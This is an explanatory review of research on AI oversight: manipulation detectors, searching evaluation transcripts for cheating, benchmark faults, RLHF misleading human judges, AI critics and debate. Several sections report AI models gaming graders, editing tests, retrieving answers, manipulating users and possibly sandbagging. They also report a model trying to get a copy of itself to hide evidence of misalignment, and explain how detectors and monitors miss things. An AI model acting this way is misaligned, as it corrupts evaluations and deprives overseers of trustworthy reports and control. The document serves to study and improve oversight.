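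In a test where guessing would score 50%, the trained detectors were right 79% of the time, while general AI models without this training averaged at most 62%. The detectors also worked on unfamiliar models and on models instructed to hide their goal. This supports Davidson's preference for narrow detectors and suggests that a developer can train them on one group of AIs and use them on another.

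However, half the replies in that test were manipulative. If only 100 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, and the detector were equally accurate on manipulative and honest ones, it would correctly flag 79 and wrongly flag 189, so only about 29% of its warnings would be right.

*AI Watchdog* had a similar problem with false alarms. Each of its 150 participants received 28 AI replies, ten of which the researchers had planned to be manipulative. Among people who saw warnings they could dismiss, the detector missed about one of the ten on average and raised about four alarms on the other 18. Most of those four were probably mistakes, since human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the replies that were supposed to be ordinary. If the error rates stayed the same but only one reply in ten were manipulative, about 30% of the warnings would be correct.

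The warnings still reduced the rate at which people followed the AI's manipulative suggestions, from 72% to 54%. Half of the people without protection chose a hotel that was more expensive and worse rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the warnings. Two other methods worked less well. People followed the suggestions 63% of the time when they had to write a reply to each warning, and about 60% of the time when they were briefed beforehand on the kinds of manipulation they would meet. Neither result differed reliably from having no protection, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

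Accurate labels may help much more. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the chat window labelled manipulative replies and explained what the AI was doing. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them. But the labels came from the plan the manipulative AI wrote out before each reply, and no real untrusted AI will provide such a plan. When the researchers used an AI classifier instead, its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators.

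The two annotators agreed only moderately, which is a problem for a method that relies on people to check the detectors. Their agreement score was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators working with Jiang and colleagues reached 0.69, perhaps because they were looking for one narrowly defined behaviour. Davidson's analyser may therefore have to describe techniques quite narrowly. Everyone in Smith and colleagues' experiment talked to a manipulative AI, so the result doesn't show whether false alarms would turn people against an honest one.

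Short general warnings may carry less of that risk. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which hasn't yet been peer reviewed, such warnings cut the AI's influence by about 48% without significantly reducing people's trust in AI generally. The study didn't test whether teaching people particular techniques would help more.

Psychologists have studied that kind of teaching as *inoculation*, in which people practise on weakened examples of manipulation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many experiments, which found that the resistance people gain extends to arguments the training never covered. But *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which such training made people better at recognising emotional manipulation, but no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think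 about accuracy. A reviewer needs to be good at telling true from false, so a developer should test for that directly.

### The cost, and what could leak

Hackenburg and colleagues needed about seven months and over 7,000 participants to measure persuasion. Each round of Davidson's cycle would need new participants, and he worries that a careful developer with only a three-month lead over its competitors wouldn't have time for it. The most useful participants are the people who normally score the AI's work, and they could instead spend those hours judging more carefully. This is why he wants the experiments to already be part of the developer's routine.

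Testing on simulated people would be quicker than testing on real ones. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models on simulated users and had an AI judge the conversations, though it acknowledges that such a judge may miss subtle or new forms of manipulation. According to *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which collected conversations with 1,035 real participants, most tests for detecting manipulation have no connection to its effects on people. A developer could run early rounds cheaply with simulated people, but would still need real people to learn whether a technique works on its reviewers.

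If the persuader finds a technique that works on almost everyone, the developer has dangerous knowledge. Davidson admits that the research could do harm if powerful techniques leaked before defences were ready. Replying to Davidson's post, Roger Dearnaley compared the plan to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He struggled to think of anyone he would trust with the results, and asked how one could train the public to resist a technique without revealing it. He suggested that it might be best to record how hard the techniques were to find, then destroy the techniques themselves. David Johnston, another commenter, would first ask whether the research would create deceptive techniques that nobody would otherwise develop. He thought people might develop tools for large-scale deception anyway because they are so useful, in which case defenders lose less by studying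 them.

There is some evidence that a list of techniques would add little to what attackers can already do. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which an AI with a simple manipulative goal was as effective as one that used established psychological strategies. Dearnaley also pointed out that humans have probably evolved to resist deception by one another, so an extremely effective trick might take superhuman ability to carry out. The debaters' small gains from studying the AI are consistent with that idea, although much of their disadvantage was due to typing speed.

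The persuader and the data for training another one look more dangerous than the list. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly to protect personal data and partly because conversations marked with their effect on people could help someone train a persuasive AI. Davidson's cycle would produce large amounts of such data. The detectors would also need some protection, since an attacker with a copy could keep rewriting a message until it raised no warning.

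### What the persuader might not reveal

The cycle stops when the persuader produces nothing new, which would also happen if it were holding back. Davidson concedes that a misaligned AI might realise it was helping to strengthen human defences and perform badly on purpose, and he thinks this is especially risky with superhuman systems. He would reward the analyser for varied ideas and train it to include any technique it had left out that people or other AIs thought of. This can't reveal a technique that nobody else thinks of. The developer could also compare the persuader with the ordinary models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and should be suspicious if it did worse than they did despite its special training. A slightly better result would be much less informative, because the developer wouldn't know how well the persuader could have done.

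Even a persuader that tries its hardest may miss techniques that work in only one setting. Jiang and colleagues' detectors coped well with new models but did worse when the customer had a kind of problem that was absent from the detectors' training. Davidson proposes testing regularly in many settings and using statements from real work. How well this can work depends partly on how much manipulation has to be tailored to the individual. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages matched to a person's psychology significantly more persuasive, and a large later study that found only a small benefit. A general list of techniques would be more useful if the later result holds up.

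Some manipulation may also be beyond human understanding. Davidson guesses his method might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times as much effective computing power as those they could otherwise supervise, but he doubts it would work for an AI with an "IQ" of 400.

Davidson would look for manipulation by omission statistically, across many answers. He suggests describing a dispute between two groups, asking the AI which is in the wrong, and then repeating the question with other groups in their place. The calendar company could do the same with suppliers by swapping the names on otherwise identical records and checking whether the AI's recommendation changes with the name. This test requires questioning the AI repeatedly, so an outside auditor who sees only finished conversations can't run it. Jiang and colleagues also found that telling from a conversation whether the operator had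 set a goal became unreliable when the AI was instructed to hide it.

Training the persuader also requires statements whose truth somebody can establish. Wei Dai, who has written about how AI might reason about philosophy, asked what would happen with philosophical questions. There is no list of philosophical truths and falsehoods to train on, people disagree about what separates a good argument from manipulation, and some deceptive techniques might be specific to philosophy.

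Lukas Finnveden replied that where we can't check answers, the default is to train AIs to imitate human reasoning or to give arguments that people think are good. He saw few ways to do better. One was to find habits of reasoning that work on questions we can check and apply them to questions we can't, which is what Davidson proposes for recognising misleading arguments. Finnveden added that human philosophy may have begun this way, because evolution selected our ancestors for success at practical tasks and the abilities they gained also made them better at philosophy.

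Dai agreed that this could help, but thought philosophical reasoning might partly be a different kind of thinking that practice on factual questions wouldn't capture. The disagreement matters outside philosophy too, because one of Davidson's examples of a statement for the persuader to argue about is an evaluation of an AI safety plan. For many such plans, nobody can yet tell whether the evaluation is true.

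## Finding loopholes in AI evaluations from their records

An organisation that has tested many AIs probably has examples of cheating in its records, so it may not need to train an AI to cheat. To measure what a model can do, testers usually give it a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks, and let a program score the results. Often no person reads the answers, so flattery doesn't help, but a model can still get a higher score than it deserves because of security loopholes or badly written rules.

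Each attempt by an agent leaves a record. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), this record contains the task's instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, the commands it gave its tools and the tools' output. Helper AIs can search thousands of these records for runs in which a model succeeded in a way the testers didn't intend. In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published an account of searching its own past evaluations this way.

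### What counts as cheating

In their account, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluators wanted a task to measure and the task they built, so that its success no longer measures the intended skill. The model doesn't have to break a written rule. CAISI's *Background* adds that evaluators needn't decide whether the model understood that they would object. An innocent shortcut spoils the measurement as much as a deliberate one, and it is unfair to models that keep to the spirit of the task. This makes cheating easier to identify, but it also means that cases counted as cheating may not be dishonest.

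Hamin and Edelman divide the cases into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that reveals the answer and that nobody doing the real job would have. The information might be on a public website or in a file left in the test environment by mistake. Answers that a model memorised during training are a separate problem. In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by making code pass its tests without fixing the fault. Padding the calendar report with easy checks would be similar.

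### How CAISI searched its records

CAISI had far too many records to read by hand, and spot checks can easily miss rare behaviour, so it built the system described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three different AI reviewers each received the record of a run, the model's score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The list gave examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and had an "other" category for anything new.

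Each reviewer named the type of cheating, pointed to the messages where it happened, gave its reasons and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also marked whether the cheating had directly produced a successful result. CAISI averaged the ratings and reported cases that scored at least 5. If a reviewer that flags nothing counts as zero, a confidence of 10 from only one of the three reviewers gives an average of 3.3, so at least two have to flag the case. This reduces false alarms but could miss cheating that only one reviewer flags.

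People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. Their checks couldn't add cases that the AI reviewers had missed, so the figures are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the model had to do | How it cheated | Share of all records in which cheating led to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve puzzles from hacking competitions | Looked up published answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in open-source software | Looked at a later version of the software | 0.1% |
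| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real faults in open-source software | Passed the tests without a genuine repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Attack a test server through one specified weakness | Produced the required effect by another route | 4.8% |

The shares are small partly because they average over models that behaved differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that only OpenAI's o4-mini had gamed the tests, on five of the 498 tasks it attempted. This added about one percentage point to its score, enough to change the order of two closely matched models. On CVE-Bench, the cheating was concentrated in certain tasks where several models had found loopholes, so repairing a few tasks could remove much of the problem.

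Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models altered the tests but gained nothing, because the scoring system restores the original tests before using them. These failures show evaluators which protections prevent cheating. Removing the restoring step to save time, for example, would open a loophole that models have already tried to exploit.

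Newer models may cheat more often, or more successfully. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

### From a flag to a repaired test

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how a search for suspicious runs led to changes in the evaluations.

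CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewers, telling them, for example, to flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. This seems sensible at an early stage, because someone can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a trick that nobody flags may stay in the benchmark for years.

A person then read the messages that the AI reviewers had cited and decided whether the model had cheated. CAISI stored these decisions to test later versions of its system against them. When the AI reviewers disagreed, CAISI looked for an unclear rule in their instructions and rewrote it. Many false alarms occurred because the reviewers couldn't tell from a record whether the model had passed or what solution the task's designers intended. The reviewers became more reliable once CAISI gave them that information.

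*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends that people also check a sample of the records that the AI reviewers passed, to find out how much the reviewers miss. In the guide's worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity benchmark, and it turned out that they were sometimes refusing the tasks. A search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of the refusals. An AI reviewer that sorted the records into four categories agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time. Cheating will often be harder to spot than a refusal, and according to the guide, AI reviewers are better at detecting explicit signs of it than subtle ones.

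Once a person has confirmed a loophole, the evaluator can repair the task. CAISI took its coding evaluations completely offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, it still lets models install software packages and visit a few approved websites, because models use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Blocking all internet access would prevent some cheating but make the test less like real work. Evaluators can also delete files that leak answers, stop the model from editing anything the scoring program uses, or add tests the model can't see.

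Some of the faults were in CAISI's instructions. It had never told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional details of the weakness, although it thought it reasonable for them to download and study the software's source code. In its new instructions, CAISI allows models to study the source code but bans published analyses of the weakness. It also warns models that they will fail if they produce the required effect in some other way. With the clearer rules, the AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

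A rule that nobody enforces can make the comparison worse, since models that obey it score lower than models that ignore it. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding and discarding the runs that contain them afterwards. If they are common, the evaluator can add an AI judge that automatically fails any run that breaks a rule, but the judge's own weaknesses can then affect the score.

The last step is to run the repaired test, because the old records can't show how a model would have done without the loophole. CAISI reports that scores fell by about 15% when Scale AI, which also evaluates models, blocked access to one website that hosted many benchmarks. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor had an AI agent audit records from SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8, the model had retrieved an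 existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor closed off those sources and ran the benchmark again, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

If Cursor had instead gone back to the old results and failed every run that used a retrieved repair, the score would have been about 32%. The model could apparently do most of those tasks without retrieving the repair, but had taken the easier way. Hyrax reports Cursor's figures second-hand, so they deserve some caution. But the gap between 32% and 73% is a good reason to rerun a test instead of only counting the cheating runs as failures.

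### When the score depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its *50% time horizon*, but couldn't get a usable figure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this horizon as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours, which doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours.

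METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited, sometimes to get at hidden tests or answers. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

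The same runs can give very different results depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on the other four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than these tasks. If the four runs are left out, the rate is 50%, but it is based on six runs instead of ten. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

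METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, because undetected cheating would still count as success. But the model may also have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently did for Cursor, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

The choice of rule affects how models compare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The choice also matters for safety decisions. METR concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, but loopholes in the test meant that the evidence it had collected independently couldn't settle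 the question. It had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Benchmarks with faulty scoring

A score can be badly wrong even if no model has cheated. Three audits in 2026 found many errors in well-known benchmarks, and the auditors used AI to different degrees.

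OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the benchmark's tests by people rather than AI. OpenAI选 selected 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs, and gave each to at least six experienced software engineers. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the code and so failed correct solutions. Other tests checked for features that the instructions never mentioned. Three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024, when OpenAI was creating the benchmark to remove faults of this kind, but they missed at least 82 faulty problems.

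In a separate part of that audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the problems and find out whether they had memorised the answers. A judge model graded what their responses revealed. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

OpenAI also used AI to find faults in SWE-bench Pro, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at 731 tasks, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times by running its tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher reviewed the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken. They formed their own opinions before seeing the AI's analysis, which should have limited anchoring.

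People confirmed between 70% and 87% of the filter's flags, so it was a good guide to where problems lay. But neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken ones the filter missed. The agents and the researcher were also weaker at spotting incomplete tests, an important fault that lets an unfinished repair pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, engineers most often chose this as the main problem, compared with 4.1% for the agents and the researcher. An incomplete test becomes a loophole when a model learns to do only what the test checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of another kind of loophole, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

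OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement only months after making it. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken ones, so high scores partly measured something other than the ability to write good code.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also used AI to audit FrontierMath, its set of very difficult maths problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath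 v2* (2026) says that models' scores rose after the corrections while their ranking stayed broadly the same, as one would expect if the old errors had penalised correct answers from every model.

### What old records can't reveal

A review of records finds only the loopholes that some model has already tried. It can correct the old score and protect the next round of testing, but it can't undo the effects of the last round. If a developer was using the scores for training, the model has already received its reward, and in some test runs in 2026, agents reached real computer systems. Searching for loopholes before testing can find them sooner, though it may miss tricks that turn up in thousands of ordinary runs.

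Evaluators can help protect one another's tests by sharing what they find in their own. The public leaderboard for SWE-bench includes records of the runs, so when users discovered that models could see later repairs in a project's history, other people could check which results this had affected. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published records that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they weren't. Publishing full solutions is riskier, because they may end up in a model's training data. CAISI suggests that benchmark designers might release them only on request.

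The method also depends on models leaving visible signs of what they did. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. But OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It doesn't think an evaluation before release can rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

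## What human judges miss, with and without an AI critic

An AI that learns from human verdicts can raise its score by being right more often or by making its wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the second effect.

They compared small language models before and after such training on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve puzzles. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None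 of the judges knew whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model.

After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, although the share that was correct barely rose. They also accepted many more wrong answers. The table counts only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
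|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments that people judging this task would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers that chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing each puzzle's two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The wrong programs had become harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, including one that passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The reward explains much of this. Wen and colleagues had watched people check programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, and it learned to do that.

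Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the training software cut off most of each story, so the model usually couldn't have found the answer. A second model, which calculated the rewards, was not given the story. As a result, the first model had almost no way to earn a high reward except by sounding convincing. When they repeated one reading experiment with whole stories, accuracy rose along with the reward.

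They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With those changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even when they cut the stories short again, so the bugs may not be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the human judging or the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the story from judges simulates having no time to read it.

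The study is best treated as a historical example of what hurried people accept from a model that has learned to sound right even when it can't find the correct answer. It is poor evidence of how often normal training produces such a model.

### Showing the judge a critique

An AI critic might help a hurried reviewer by showing her where to look. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early OpenAI test of this idea. People listed every fault they could find in a short summary of one aspect of a longer text. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the same model that wrote the AI summaries, which they could use, edit or ignore. People with critiques found about 50% more faults and took only a little longer. Most of the extra faults were minor, though they found more serious ones too.

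To check whether the longer lists of faults came from people accepting bad complaints, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Readers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided complaints valid, and 71% of the aided ones. The critiques did help, but even with no time limit and a page of suggestions, readers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

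Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own answers, though those answers were harder to fault. Models could sometimes detect that a summary was poor without being able to identify what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't clearly shrink with size. Such a critic could flag a report as poor for the calendar company's reviewer, but she'd still have to find the problem herself.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to critique computer code. Contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug into each and wrote down what it was. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew about the bug, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. People training critics often can't tell whether an obscure complaint is right, and inserting a known bug avoids this common problem.

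Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on a typical program. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models, but these contractors were typical of those OpenAI employed to produce training data. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

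The models also invented more bugs than people did. A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to include the real fault, and more likely to include false or petty ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by producing 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

*total = predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised*

Suppose one critique flags two passages in the calendar report and has a predicted rating of 5. Another flags six passages and has a rating of 3.5, because some of its complaints look doubtful. With a bonus of 0.2 per passage, the shorter critique scores higher, 5.4 to 4.7. With a bonus of 0.5, the longer one scores higher, 6.5 to 6. The larger bonus suits a company that would rather investigate an imaginary leak than miss a real one. McAleese and colleagues don't know which bonus would produce the best training data,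 because they would have to train a separate model with each one to find out.

False complaints can make a critic unusable. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an educational product whose AI evaluators sent suspect answers to human analysts. The evaluators' main failure in practice was that they raised too many false alarms.

People can remove some of an AI critic's false complaints. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer invented ones. They deleted comments much more often than they added them, so they were mostly checking the critic's work.

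Checking an AI's assessments is also hard. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and disputed 10% of the correct assessments. Noticing an error often did not change their verdicts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

### Which errors AI models can find

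A critic needs to notice that something is wrong and then identify it correctly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested these abilities separately in *FindTheFlaws*. They assembled five collections of long answers, covering subjects from medicine and law to programming and the invented language Lojban, and had experts check the answers and mark or describe errors. They then asked five AI models whether each answer was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

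For the medical collection, they deliberately chose mostly questions that an earlier model, GPT-4, had answered wrongly. They also gave the task to individual clinicians.

| Judge | Flawed answers recognised as flawed | Correct answers accepted | Flawed answers in which the judge named the experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78% | 100% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 95% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 94% | 36% |
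| GPT-4o | 48% | 98% | 30% |
| One clinician | 44% | 92% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 100% | 5% |

The two best models were much better at spotting flawed answers than a clinician working alone, while Llama accepted three quarters of them. Every judge was worse at naming the error than at noticing that there was one. Saunders and colleagues found something similar in 2022. This matters to a reviewer because a critic that correctly flags a report as flawed but identifies the wrong test as the problem will lead her to check the wrong part of the report.

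No model was best at everything. The Claude models were best at naming errors in legal arguments, where o3-mini did unusually badly. On programming problems, o3-mini's verdicts were right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for human programmers and 68% for Llama. All the models did much worse than human experts on Lojban. A developer choosing a critic for software reports should therefore test it on that kind of report.

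A model with a high detection rate can also raise many false alarms. On a set of graduate-level science problems, o3-mini recognised 96% of the flawed solutions but rejected 45% of the correct ones. If one solution in ten were flawed, about four in five of its warnings would be wrong.

The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in the reasoning 24% of the time, and human programmers did so only 26% of the time. Anyone checking a critic faces this problem, since the critic may correctly say that a program is broken but give the wrong reason.

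These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher. Another AI judged whether each description of an error matched the expert's, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured certain styles of explanation.

### Letting two AIs argue

A reviewer who sees only the critic's complaints can't tell how the AI being criticized would answer them. In *debate*, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If one AI says the calendar program keeps employees' data private, the other only has to point to one outgoing message that contains their appointments.

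Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears from a single AI that must argue for whichever answer the researchers assign it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. A reviewer reading one report is in much the same position as this judge, except that she doesn't know how often the report will be wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after either a debate between AIs or advice from a single AI. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. The advantage of debate was 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 4.7% among sceptics, so debate helped less in the group more likely to start out wrong. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared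 with 70.1% for the human judges.

A newer experiment had a similar result for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a change unlikely to be due to chance. With one adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0). Even after the debates, the human judges were still wrong about 42% of the time. The weaker AI judges did not correct themselves, so a developer can't assume that a weaker model can replace the human.

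Consultancy may be too weak a baseline for debate. An adviser told to defend a false answer has an incentive to hide the evidence, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this caused many of the judges' mistakes in experiments with human advisers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which the strongest baseline was *double consultancy*, where the judge hears separate cases for both answers but the advisers never reply to each other. So some of the benefit of debate may come simply from hearing both sides.

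*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by removing the forced lying. A stronger model gives an answer, a critic tests it, and a weaker judge decides what reward it deserves. The paper compares this setup with the same one without the critic. The setup is closer to how a developer would use debate in training.

Debate can also help judges when AIs are very persuasive, as they already are in conversations about politics. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate with a more persuasive single adviser. In a debate, persuasive skill also helps the side that is telling the truth. Debate only works if the judge can follow the argument, so Karnofsky's worry about disputes that no human can settle applies here too.

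### Using critics to rewrite the judging instructions

In all of these experiments, the reviewer sees the critic's notes alongside the report. A company can also use critics in advance, running them on sample reports to find out what its reviewers tend to overlook, and then rewrite the instructions. The reviewer may then never see a critique.

Notes beside a report can point out a fault that nobody has seen before. But the reviewer has to decide each time, often in a hurry, whether to believe them. When the company rewrites its instructions, an expert can spend a whole day on one complaint, and every later reviewer benefits. However, the new instructions will only cover the kinds of fault that turned up in the samples.

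McAleese and colleagues provide the closest evidence that critics could be useful for this. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24% of those cases, the second reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without a critique, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers as similarly poor.

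That comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had criticized, and the criticism may have influenced the reviewer. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that the original raters had missed, most of them outside programming, the subject it was trained on. Somebody could sort such errors by type and tell raters what to look for. McAleese and colleagues used them to test the critic and didn't measure whether better instructions would have prevented the raters' mistakes.

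The calendar company could do it like this. Its current instructions tell reviewers to "check that the report covers data handling".

1. The company takes 40 reports that its reviewers accepted last year and has several critics write complaints about each.
2. An engineer investigates. Many complaints are petty or wrong, but nine reports share a real fault: the AI looked for outgoing data while the calendar was still empty. She adds some appointments and repeats the tests, and two of the nine programs send the appointments to an outside server.
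3. The reviewers had followed their instructions, since all nine reports did cover data handling. The judgement lapse was in the rule. The company replaces it with: "Find the test for outgoing data. Reject the report if the calendar was empty during the test or the network log is missing. Open the log and check that every address belongs to an approved service."
4. Reviewers who haven't seen these reports judge 40 new ones, 20 of them with planted faults. Half the reviewers use the old instructions and half use the new ones.

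Suppose reviewers with the old instructions accept 12 of the 20 faulty reports and reject one of the 20 sound ones. With the new instructions, they accept four faulty reports and reject two sound ones. Faulty reports are probably much rarer in real work, which would make this trade less favorable. If 50 of every 1,000 reports were faulty, reviewers with the new instructions would catch 20 more faulty reports and wrongly reject about 48 more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do compared with the effort of giving a sound report a second look.

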